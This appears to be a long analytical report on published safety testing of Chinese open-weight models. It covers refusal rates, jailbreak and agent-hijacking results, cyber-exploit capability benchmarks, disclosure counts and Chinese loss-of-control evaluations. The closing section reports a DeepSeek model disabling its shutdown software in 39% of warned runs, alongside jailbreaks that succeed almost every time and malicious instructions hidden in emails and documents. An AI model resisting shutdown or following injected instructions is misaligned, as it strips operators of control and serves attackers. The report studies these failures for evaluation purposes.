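Moonshot's results for R1 fit FAR.AI's February 2025 report that the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by subject and was worse for fraud and cybercrime. In Moonshot's tests, R1 passed 73% of the iterative jailbreak tests about harmful content but only 26% of those about crime.

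All of this is refusal and jailbreak testing. Moonshot did not test what Kimi K2 could do for an attacker, or how it behaved when it had a chance to deceive or resist its operators. OpenAI published a figure for Kimi K2's biology knowledge a month later, while assessing gpt-oss. Moonshot's prompt injection tests did not cover agent hijacking, because the malicious text was in the prompt and not hidden in an email or web page. Some of the 47 subjects involved outside tools, but Moonshot cautioned that such tests suit agents better and may have "limited relevance" for a plain language model. The report therefore gives little information about how safely Kimi K2 works as an agent, although it describes the model as "built for agentic intelligence".

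### Kimi K3 and a test before the download

A year later, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own services before releasing the weights. In the launch post, Kimi (2026), the company promised to release them by 27 July and deferred further details of its evaluations to a technical report.

The British and American governments used the interval to test Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. One of the assessment's tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 succeeded 32% of the time, according to *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026).

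Anyone deciding whether to download Kimi K3 could therefore read a capability test first, which had not been possible for R1 or Kimi K2. The test covered only cyberattacks, and Agarwal notes that no comparable audit of the model's alignment came with the release. Testing before release was still an improvement, because Moonshot could have withheld the weights if the governments had found something alarming. CAISI's 2025 studies came too late for that. Moonshot later reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

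### Alibaba's filter

Alibaba's disclosures affect more people than Moonshot's. According to Stanford HAI, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. But Qwen3's documentation had almost nothing on the five safety practices that Casper and colleagues looked for, so readers could learn more about how Qwen3 handles jailbreaks from Moonshot's tests.

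Alibaba did publish detailed results for Qwen3Guard, the filter it offers alongside its models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of Arabic language models that uses the filter, describes two versions, each in three sizes. One classifies a finished prompt or answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, and identifies the type of harm and whether an answer was a refusal. The other checks an answer as the model writes it, so a provider could stop a dangerous reply partway. DeepSeek's guardrail reviews an exchange only after R1 has answered.

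The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that the first version of the filter scored highest on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. These scores measure how accurately the filter sorts harmful text from harmless text. They don't show how often Qwen3 itself, which can be downloaded without the filter, produces harmful text, so they are not results for any of the four kinds of test (refusal, jailbreak, capability and propensity).

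The averages also overstate the filter's performance. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Alibaba calculated its averages from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Suppose strict mode scored 90 on one benchmark and 70 on another, while loose mode scored 75 and 85. Either mode would average 80, but picking the better one each time gives 87.5. This is partly reasonable, since benchmarks differ on where to draw the line and the two modes exist for that reason, but a business has to choose a mode before it knows what its users will send.

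### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Z.ai's record seems to have improved. Casper and colleagues found none of their five practices in the documentation for GLM-4.5, released in 2025. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from 2026, came closest of the Chinese releases SemiAnalysis examined to an assessment of dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. CAISI had by then tested the defences of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The other releases offered little by comparison, but GLM-5.3 still puts Z.ai ahead of DeepSeek, whose *Nature* supplement had no capability tests.

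DeepSeek published safety results for R1 and V3 but not for V3.1, which was already public when the supplement came out in September 2025. The hijacking and jailbreak rates for V3.1 come from CAISI, and the jailbreak rates for V4 Pro come from FAR.AI. A buyer of the newer models would most want these figures, and outside groups could produce them only after release.

The main results for these four developers' models are as follows.

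| Release | Who published results | When | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | DeepSeek | September 2025, months after the weights | Refusal, jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | September 2025, after the weights | Jailbreak, hijacking, capability |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | FAR.AI | 2026, after the weights | Jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025, after the weights | Refusal, jailbreak |
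| Kimi K3 | UK and US governments | July 2026, four days before the weights | Capability (cyber only) |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | October 2025 | Accuracy of a filter |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 2026 | Capability, in part |

### SemiAnalysis counts 857 releases

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published a much broader count, covering releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). A developer qualified only if it had published an actual test result that could be matched to a specific model. Results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities all counted, Antipov reports.

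| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched result, after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Matched result, timing not given in press accounts | 6 | 0.7% |
| In neither main group | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Total | 857 | 100% |

News reports most often gave figures of 31 releases with a matched result and 813 with no disclosure, which add up to 844. They do not explain the other 13 releases. Most likely, the developers of those 13 published something about safety that did not meet the standard, such as a result for a whole family of models or a description of testing without figures. Adding all 13 to the 31 would raise the share only to 5.1%.

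When safety test results came after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. That median is shorter than the 240 days DeepSeek took for R1, but early users have often built a model into their products within six weeks.

Only four of the nine launch-day disclosures covered behavioural safety. Just three documents included tests for cyber or biological capabilities, which matter most once someone has removed a model's refusals.

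In SemiAnalysis's data, 93% of reasoning models had no published results, slightly less than the 94.9% for all releases. Antipov calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap because of the 93% figure. That figure is troubling because reasoning models are generally the most capable, but the data do not show that developers neglected them more than other models.

### How much depends on what counts as a release

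The 857 releases average about 95 per company, far more than the number of major models any of them has built, so many must be variants that differ in size, purpose or date. Stanford HAI's list of the 25 highest-ranked open-weight models in December 2025 shows how quickly variants accumulate, with nine entries from Alibaba and seven from DeepSeek, including two for V3.1, one of them with its reasoning mode on.

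Counting each variant separately makes a low percentage almost inevitable. A company that publishes excellent results for its largest model but releases seven smaller versions the same day has covered only one release in eight, or 12.5%. Companies with large model families also have the most influence on the total. Stanford HAI notes that Alibaba can maintain models in many sizes and for many purposes, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship. A count dominated by Alibaba's variants would reveal little about the other eight companies, and the press accounts of SemiAnalysis's study do not break down the 31 results by developer. The count shows that Tencent and MiniMax belong to a group that discloses little, but not how either compares with the rest.

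Counting variants may greatly exaggerate how rarely developers publish any results. As a rough illustration, if only one release in ten was a major model, leaving 86, and all the published results belonged to those 86, the share with any result would rise from 3.6% to 36%. The share with a result by launch would rise from 1.1% to only about 10%, so even under this generous assumption, developers would still rarely have published results by launch.

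Some variants also warrant separate safety tests. R1's results are a poor guide to its six distilled models because DeepSeek made those without R1's harmlessness training. Leaving out every variant would hide gaps like this one. A compressed copy of a model usually behaves much like the original, so a separate safety report for it would add little.

The long time span also lowers the percentage. The count starts in 2021, so it includes models from before ChatGPT, when the public had little reason to ask for safety results. The share for 2025 and 2026 alone would be more relevant to anyone choosing a model now. Baidu, one of the nine companies, kept its flagship models closed until it released Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so the 857 probably include closed models. The count also leaves out other Chinese companies, such as Meituan, whose LongCat-Flash-Chat is on Stanford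 HAI's list.

### No American percentage to compare

The press accounts give no figure for American developers, so the 3.6% cannot show how far the Chinese companies are behind them. A count of published results in one country also cannot support the much stronger claim in Antipov's headline, that China threw out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley.

A fair comparison would treat small and specialised American models the same way. Google and Microsoft also release families of open-weight models in several sizes, and Casper and colleagues found little about safety practices in their documentation either. SemiAnalysis's method would probably give American companies a low percentage too.

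The difference is clearer for flagship models. Neither R1 nor Kimi K2 came with anything comparable to OpenAI's system card for o1 or its worst-case test of gpt-oss. These direct comparisons are better evidence of a gap than the 3.6% figure, though they cover only a few models.

Scorers would not all treat the late results the same way. R1 is apparently among SemiAnalysis's 31 releases with a matched result because of the *Nature* supplement. Stanford's CRFM, which gives no credit for results published after release, scored DeepSeek zero for risk evaluation. Under CRFM's rule, the relevant SemiAnalysis figure is nine.

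### The tests Chinese regulators require

SemiAnalysis looked for published results, and both press accounts warn that the companies may have tested models privately. Some private testing is close to certain in China, because a company generally has to assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. The company gives the results to the regulator but does not have to publish them.

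The main technical standard is TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a public test set based on it, with 3,100 questions across five categories and 31 subcategories of risk. The benchmark the China Unicom team used on R1, which includes questions on discrimination and "values", gives an idea of what such an assessment covers.

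Passing would show that a model usually gives acceptable answers to sensitive questions. This is mainly refusal testing, in the terms used for the other releases. It does not measure whether the model could help build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it would deceive its operators.

The rules also apply to the service, not to the weights as such. A company can use keyword lists and other guardrails to help its app comply, but the download does not include them. Even if regulators published every company's results, someone running a downloaded copy could not assume that the results applied to it.

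China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework in September 2025 to warn that AI might escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself, Chang and Hsiao report. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, adds warnings about AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of an isolated test environment, according to Antipov. But it sets no binding limits for the most powerful models, and Chinese law does not yet require their developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The rules deal mostly with applications, content and the conduct of AI agents.

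The authorities also began building a state-led safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (facts that a model invents) among the concerns behind it. Both are problems for users, but a benchmark limited to them would not fill the gap in capability testing.

### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation

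At least one company may already have gone beyond the required tests. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks and kept the results to itself. Chang and Hsiao's summary describes the evaluation as an internal assessment of the dangers DeepSeek's models might pose to public safety and social stability. DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

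The report is plausible because the *Nature* supplement, published the same month, shows that DeepSeek had staff who could run large safety tests. The supplement's warning about workable plans for explosives also suggests that they had considered the model's capabilities as well as its refusals. But anonymous sources are weak evidence for an evaluation that nobody outside the company is known to have seen.

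Even if the report is accurate, it gives users of R1 or V3.1 very little to rely on, because the newspaper could not establish the scope or timing of DeepSeek's evaluations. "Public safety" could mean help with biological weapons, while "social stability" could mean the kind of political content Chinese regulators already test for. DeepSeek might have evaluated a model before release, when a bad result could have changed the decision to release it, or months afterwards.

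The evaluation shows why SemiAnalysis's count of 813 releases without a disclosure does not mean that all 813 models were untested. DeepSeek could have removed much of the doubt, without revealing dangerous details, by publishing the models' names, the test dates, the risks covered and whether any result had delayed a release.

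## Outside tests of misuse safeguards in the 2026 models

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of its capabilities and running cost on 1 May. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's 2025 models for jailbreaks and hijacking, but it published no results on either for V4 Pro, and none on refusals.

### Eight months behind

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. It gave the model nine benchmarks in five domains and combined the results using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

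P(model *i* solves task *j*) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Unlike a plain average, this method can compare models tested on somewhat different benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough.

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

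To convert score differences into months, CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and drew a trend line through the leading models from each country. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Tasks solved | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
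| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. All three models in the table score at least 90% on GPQA and the mathematics contests, so a better model has little room to score higher. V4 Pro did much worse on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. The questions in the first two are not public, so developers can't easily train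 on them. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so private questions don't explain the whole gap.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it probably did not pick tests to embarrass DeepSeek. DeepSeek also made more modest claims in its text than in its charts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the company acknowledges in its technical paper that it lags by about three to six months.

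The main criticism of the eight-month figure is that it averages very different gaps. V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics, but far behind in cyber and abstract reasoning. CAISI weighted all five domains equally, although V4 Pro's results in cyber and abstract reasoning come from one benchmark each, and CAISI had to estimate the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Choosing other domains or weights could reasonably give a different number of months. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, doesn't account for the choice of domains or weights.

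Other estimates of the American lead vary accordingly. The Council's analysts put it at about seven months, and a Mozilla report put it at four, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The risk of misuse depends more on the gap in a particular dangerous skill than on any of these averages.

CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Low prices help attackers as well as ordinary users.

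### V4 Pro under attack

Ten days after CAISI's evaluation, FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, which covered what CAISI had left out. Its researchers asked V4 Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. The model refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks, each of which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

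DeepSeek could therefore have truthfully advertised a perfect refusal rate, even though almost anyone could jailbreak the model. The three attacks took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours and required no advanced knowledge of machine learning.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. Checking this is important because one altered model that FAR.AI tested in 2025 gave much worse answers than the original.

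The most damaging finding is that the quickest attack, a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 model, worked unchanged on V4 Pro in 100% of attempts. DeepSeek could have found this problem before release by trying the published jailbreak on its new model. It either did not check or released the weights despite knowing about the problem.

FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, the paid connection developers use to access the model. Either DeepSeek ran no effective guardrail there or the attacks got past it. DeepSeek therefore cannot object, as it could in 2025 about CAISI's tests, that its models were tested without the guardrail on its own service.

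FAR.AI's post doesn't give the number of requests, but two of the attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time overall, and a single failure in fewer than about 220 attempts would have produced a lower rate. Unless FAR.AI averaged the domains in some other way, its sample was much larger than Cisco's 50. The post also doesn't show how the researchers decided that an answer was harmful, but with rates this high, a somewhat stricter judge would hardly change the conclusion.

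Some American models also have weak safeguards. In July, FAR.AI tested four closed American models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break, and an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58.

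V4 Pro was not in that comparison, but the old V3.2 jailbreak easily meets FAR.AI's definition of universal. DeepSeek's safeguards therefore look more like those of the weaker American companies than like an industry outlier. FAR.AI also notes that defences exist for every kind of attack it used, so a company with weak safeguards could improve them.

### GLM-5.2 and the requests it did not refuse

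CAISI examined safeguards again in a July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at release. Overall it performed much like GPT-5.2, then six months old, but at cyber tasks it was closer to Opus 4.6, then four months old. It therefore lagged less in one of the areas where misuse is most worrying.

CAISI first tested the safeguards with 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading security software. It gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with few requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

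CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each, an agent gets a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The agent has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused during any of the ten tasks.

With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 31%, by the exact method used for Cisco's test. Even at that rate, the safeguards would not block most such tasks. All ten tasks came from one benchmark about one piece of software, so the result may not apply to other kinds of hacking.

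The two results are compatible because they measure responses to different signals. A person who asks for an exploit to break into a former employer's network has stated a criminal purpose, and a model can learn to refuse on that basis. The ExploitBench task includes no such statement. Security teams write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and students write them for practice, so a request like this may be legitimate.

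An agent also builds an exploit in small steps, and most of its messages involve reading code, running programs and fixing errors, as in any other programming job. If the model doesn't recognise the overall task as dangerous at the start, later messages may offer no obvious point at which to stop.

An attacker can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards without a jailbreak by leaving out the motive. The 30 malicious requests are therefore a reasonable test of how the model handles careless criminals, while the ten exploit tasks are a better test of how it handles skilled ones.

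Z.ai could train the model to refuse all exploit development, but the model would then refuse defenders too. Wei (2026), in *Hugging Face attack*, credits a Chinese model with stopping a cyberattack when American guardrails had failed, and argues that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident doesn't show which policy does less harm overall, but refusing to help defenders does harm them. Z.ai also has to make this choice once, whereas a company with a closed model can adjust its filters later.

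A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the full ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American models' guardrails for those capability tests, so refusals by outside filters did not lower their scores.

### Biology questions and hijacking

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. As with cyber, public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

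This result is the closest thing so far to a public test of the claim Dario Amodei made about DeepSeek and bioweapons in February 2025. It is consistent with his claim, since CAISI's comparison group for the safeguard tests included DeepSeek V4, but it concerns much newer models. CAISI also kept the questions private and did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a useful one. The result therefore shows weaker refusals in biology but does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

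As in CAISI's 2025 study, some of the gap may come from the American models' guardrails, which can include filters built specifically for biology.

GLM-5.2 did best on the hijacking test. CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Four attacker goals and three hiding places made 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks in a trial round, then used it in the final test. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

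That is an achievement for an open-weight model, but public attacks are the easiest to prepare for. CAISI had found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that new attacks can work far better, so it also had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, which is probably why CAISI wrote only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust.

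All the tests used GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### What Z.ai had reported

For each part of the assessment, CAISI listed any results the developer had reported beside its own findings. Under overall capability, it quoted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the "strongest open-source model" on standard coding benchmarks. Under cyber capability, it wrote, "The developer did not self-report results for cyber capabilities benchmarks." It repeated this sentence under agent security and safeguards, changing only the topic.

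Z.ai may have tested for these things privately. On launch day it compared its model's coding with Claude's, but buyers had to wait about three weeks for CAISI's report to learn anything about hijacking. Publishing a hijacking result would also have been good advertising for Z.ai, because GLM-5.2 did well.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In July, the British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, mainly for hacking ability. NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. GLM-5.2's behaviour was therefore not unique to Z.ai.

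Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for milestones on the way to a working exploit, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The last milestone is running any code the attacker chooses, and Kimi K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks. The best American models reached it in an average of 20. Their average score was 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

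Kimi K3 did better in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts shows that the attack is possible, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The governments concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

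In November, after Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI tested the model's refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the testers used the same short jailbreak for every request.

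Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before release, which should limit what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. The limit is not very strict, since the model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders can't check the company's comparison with closed models on that test.

### Dangerous requests from real users

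Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a safety test of AI agents on 3 December. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the agents had actually helped.

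On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. The large gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and M3.1 Flash, both Chinese models, suggests that a developer's choices affect compliance more than its country does.

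Kimi K3.1 Pro's 8.4% is low for this group but far above the 0.3% FAR.AI found for direct requests. Arena's requests came from people who wanted something done rather than from researchers writing obvious examples of harm, so many were probably less blunt. Arena's test also included fraud, which FAR.AI's did not, and models complied with fraud requests more often (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%).

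Models were more likely to carry out a request at least once if it was repeated. On average, they carried out 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries, and M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3%. If M3.1 Flash had had an independent 44.2% chance of carrying out a request on each try, that figure would have been about 95%. It must therefore carry out some requests nearly always and reliably refuse others. MiniMax could look for what the requests in the first group have in common.

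Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action. A tester who read only the final message would record a refusal, even though on a real computer the agent might already have sent an email or changed a file.

Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT and Claude this way, so the ranking doesn't show how they would compare.

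### Compared with 2025

| Model | Tester | Complied with plain requests | Complied under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | FAR.AI, May 2026 | 0% | 98% to 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Few malicious cyber requests | Few, using public jailbreaks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, November 2026 | 0.3% | Up to 99.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Arena, December 2026 | 8.4% of agent runs | Not tested |

Jailbreaks remain the clearest weakness. CAISI got R1-0528 to comply with 94% of malicious requests in 2025, and FAR.AI's success rate against V4 Pro was at least as high. These results show that DeepSeek had not fixed the problem despite more than a year of bad publicity. The small increase doesn't show that its safeguards got worse, because the testers, requests and attacks all changed.

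GLM-5.2 is the encouraging exception, though part of its advantage may come from differences in testing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with jailbreaks that work through ordinary prompts, while two of FAR.AI's three attacks on V4 Pro needed more control over the model than a chat window gives. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy has that control. FAR.AI's third attack needed only a prompt and worked every time, so GLM-5.2 is probably still harder to jailbreak than V4 Pro.

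The best evidence of progress is on hijacking. In 2025, agents running on R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American models. Public attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 all failed. But CAISI did not test a Z.ai model in 2025, and the company's models may already have been more resistant than DeepSeek's, so the improvement may partly reflect a difference between the two companies. CAISI had also replaced AgentDojo with its own private test, which makes the results harder to compare.

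An unchanged jailbreak rate is more serious now because the models' abilities have grown. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a jailbroken R1 solved about a sixth of the hacking puzzles. Kimi K3 has broken through an entire simulated company network, and its safeguards did not hinder the attack.

CAISI can compare capability results from different years because enough models have been tested on the same benchmarks for item response theory to place them on one scale. No comparable set of shared tests exists for safeguards. Measuring a trend would require running the same requests and attacks on R1, V3.1, V4 Pro and their successors. This is possible because the weights are open and the old models are still available. But attacks that were new in 2025 are now familiar, and a newer model might pass only because it was trained on them, so the tester would also need some new attacks.

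*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index on 1 December that could eventually help. The index runs the same five tests on dozens of models, using closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models without added filters, as CAISI does. It also includes harmless requests. The first version does not cover malicious use of tools, so it would not detect the kind of agent behaviour that Arena found. It also does not fill the gap for Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded model family, which was not the main subject of any of the 2026 government or FAR.AI tests described here.

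## Tests by Chinese evaluators for shutdown resistance and deception

The American and British tests of 2026 dealt mainly with people misusing models to do harm. They showed little about how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether an agent lets its operator switch it off. Two Beijing groups published results on this for DeepSeek's models in October and November 2026. Each found that a model interfered with its own shutdown in about 40% of the relevant tests. Both also noticed that the models often recognised that they were being tested, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

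### Red lines, yellow lines and a risk index

Chinese groups had been working towards such tests for more than a year. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. (Concordia's framework with Z.ai, specifically for open-weight models, came later.) The laboratory applied the framework to recent models in a technical report covering seven areas. Three were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation of people. The other four were about models acting outside human control: deceiving their operators, copying themselves, doing AI research without supervision, and colluding with other models.

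The framework sets two thresholds in each area. Developers can release a model below the "yellow line" with routine monitoring. A model above it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend the development or release of a model that crosses the "red line". The laboratory found no model past a red line. For deception and self-copying, it placed most models below the yellow line and some reasoning models above it.

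The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer can't control how downloaded copies are deployed. The developer therefore has to take a yellow rating into account when deciding whether to publish the weights.

The laboratory's follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came out in February 2026 and added ways to reduce the risks. *ForesightSafety Bench*, published by Tong, Zhao and colleagues the same month, criticized existing evaluations for covering too few kinds of risk and failing to detect the most advanced ones.

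Some Chinese testing is of little use to the public because the testers withhold the models' names. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models, including two from DeepSeek, made by three companies in total. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the institute's tests have found high risks, but most of the published results don't name the models. Withholding names may help persuade companies to take part, but a business choosing between DeepSeek and Qwen learns almost nothing from the results.

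Concordia did name developers when it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It tested models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combined each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index, in which capable models with weak safeguards rate worst.

The highest loss-of-control index rose 50% in a year, more than the highest index in any other domain. Cyber, biological and chemical risks from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, while biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models climbed steeply. Risks from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every domain, but Concordia singled out Grok, from the American company xAI, for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

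Concordia assessed loss-of-control risk partly with MASK, a test of honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of the models tested scored below 50. Those results are poor, but they are indirect evidence because a model that gives dishonest answers in a chat won't necessarily interfere with its own shutdown.

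Concordia also found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. This counts somewhat against Cisco's suggestion that training R1 to reason had damaged its safety, although an average across many developers can't show what happened to one model.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes in the tests or scoring, because Concordia had launched a new version of the platform behind these indices only weeks earlier. The reports do suggest that Concordia saw no sign of the loss-of-control problem going away.

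### Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 soon after its release on 17 October 2026. Fangcun says the model was the most used that week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaved as an agent, most of them propensity tests, to find out whether it would go beyond its user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

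In the shutdown test, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs after being warned that it was about to be shut down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

The news report doesn't give the number of runs, but Fangcun must have done at least 40 with the instruction to get a 2% failure rate, because one failure in fewer runs would have rounded to 3% or more. If it did only about 40 runs in each condition, the true failure rate could be anywhere from a quarter to a little over half without the instruction, and as high as 13% with it. These ranges don't overlap, so the instruction almost certainly made a real difference in this test.

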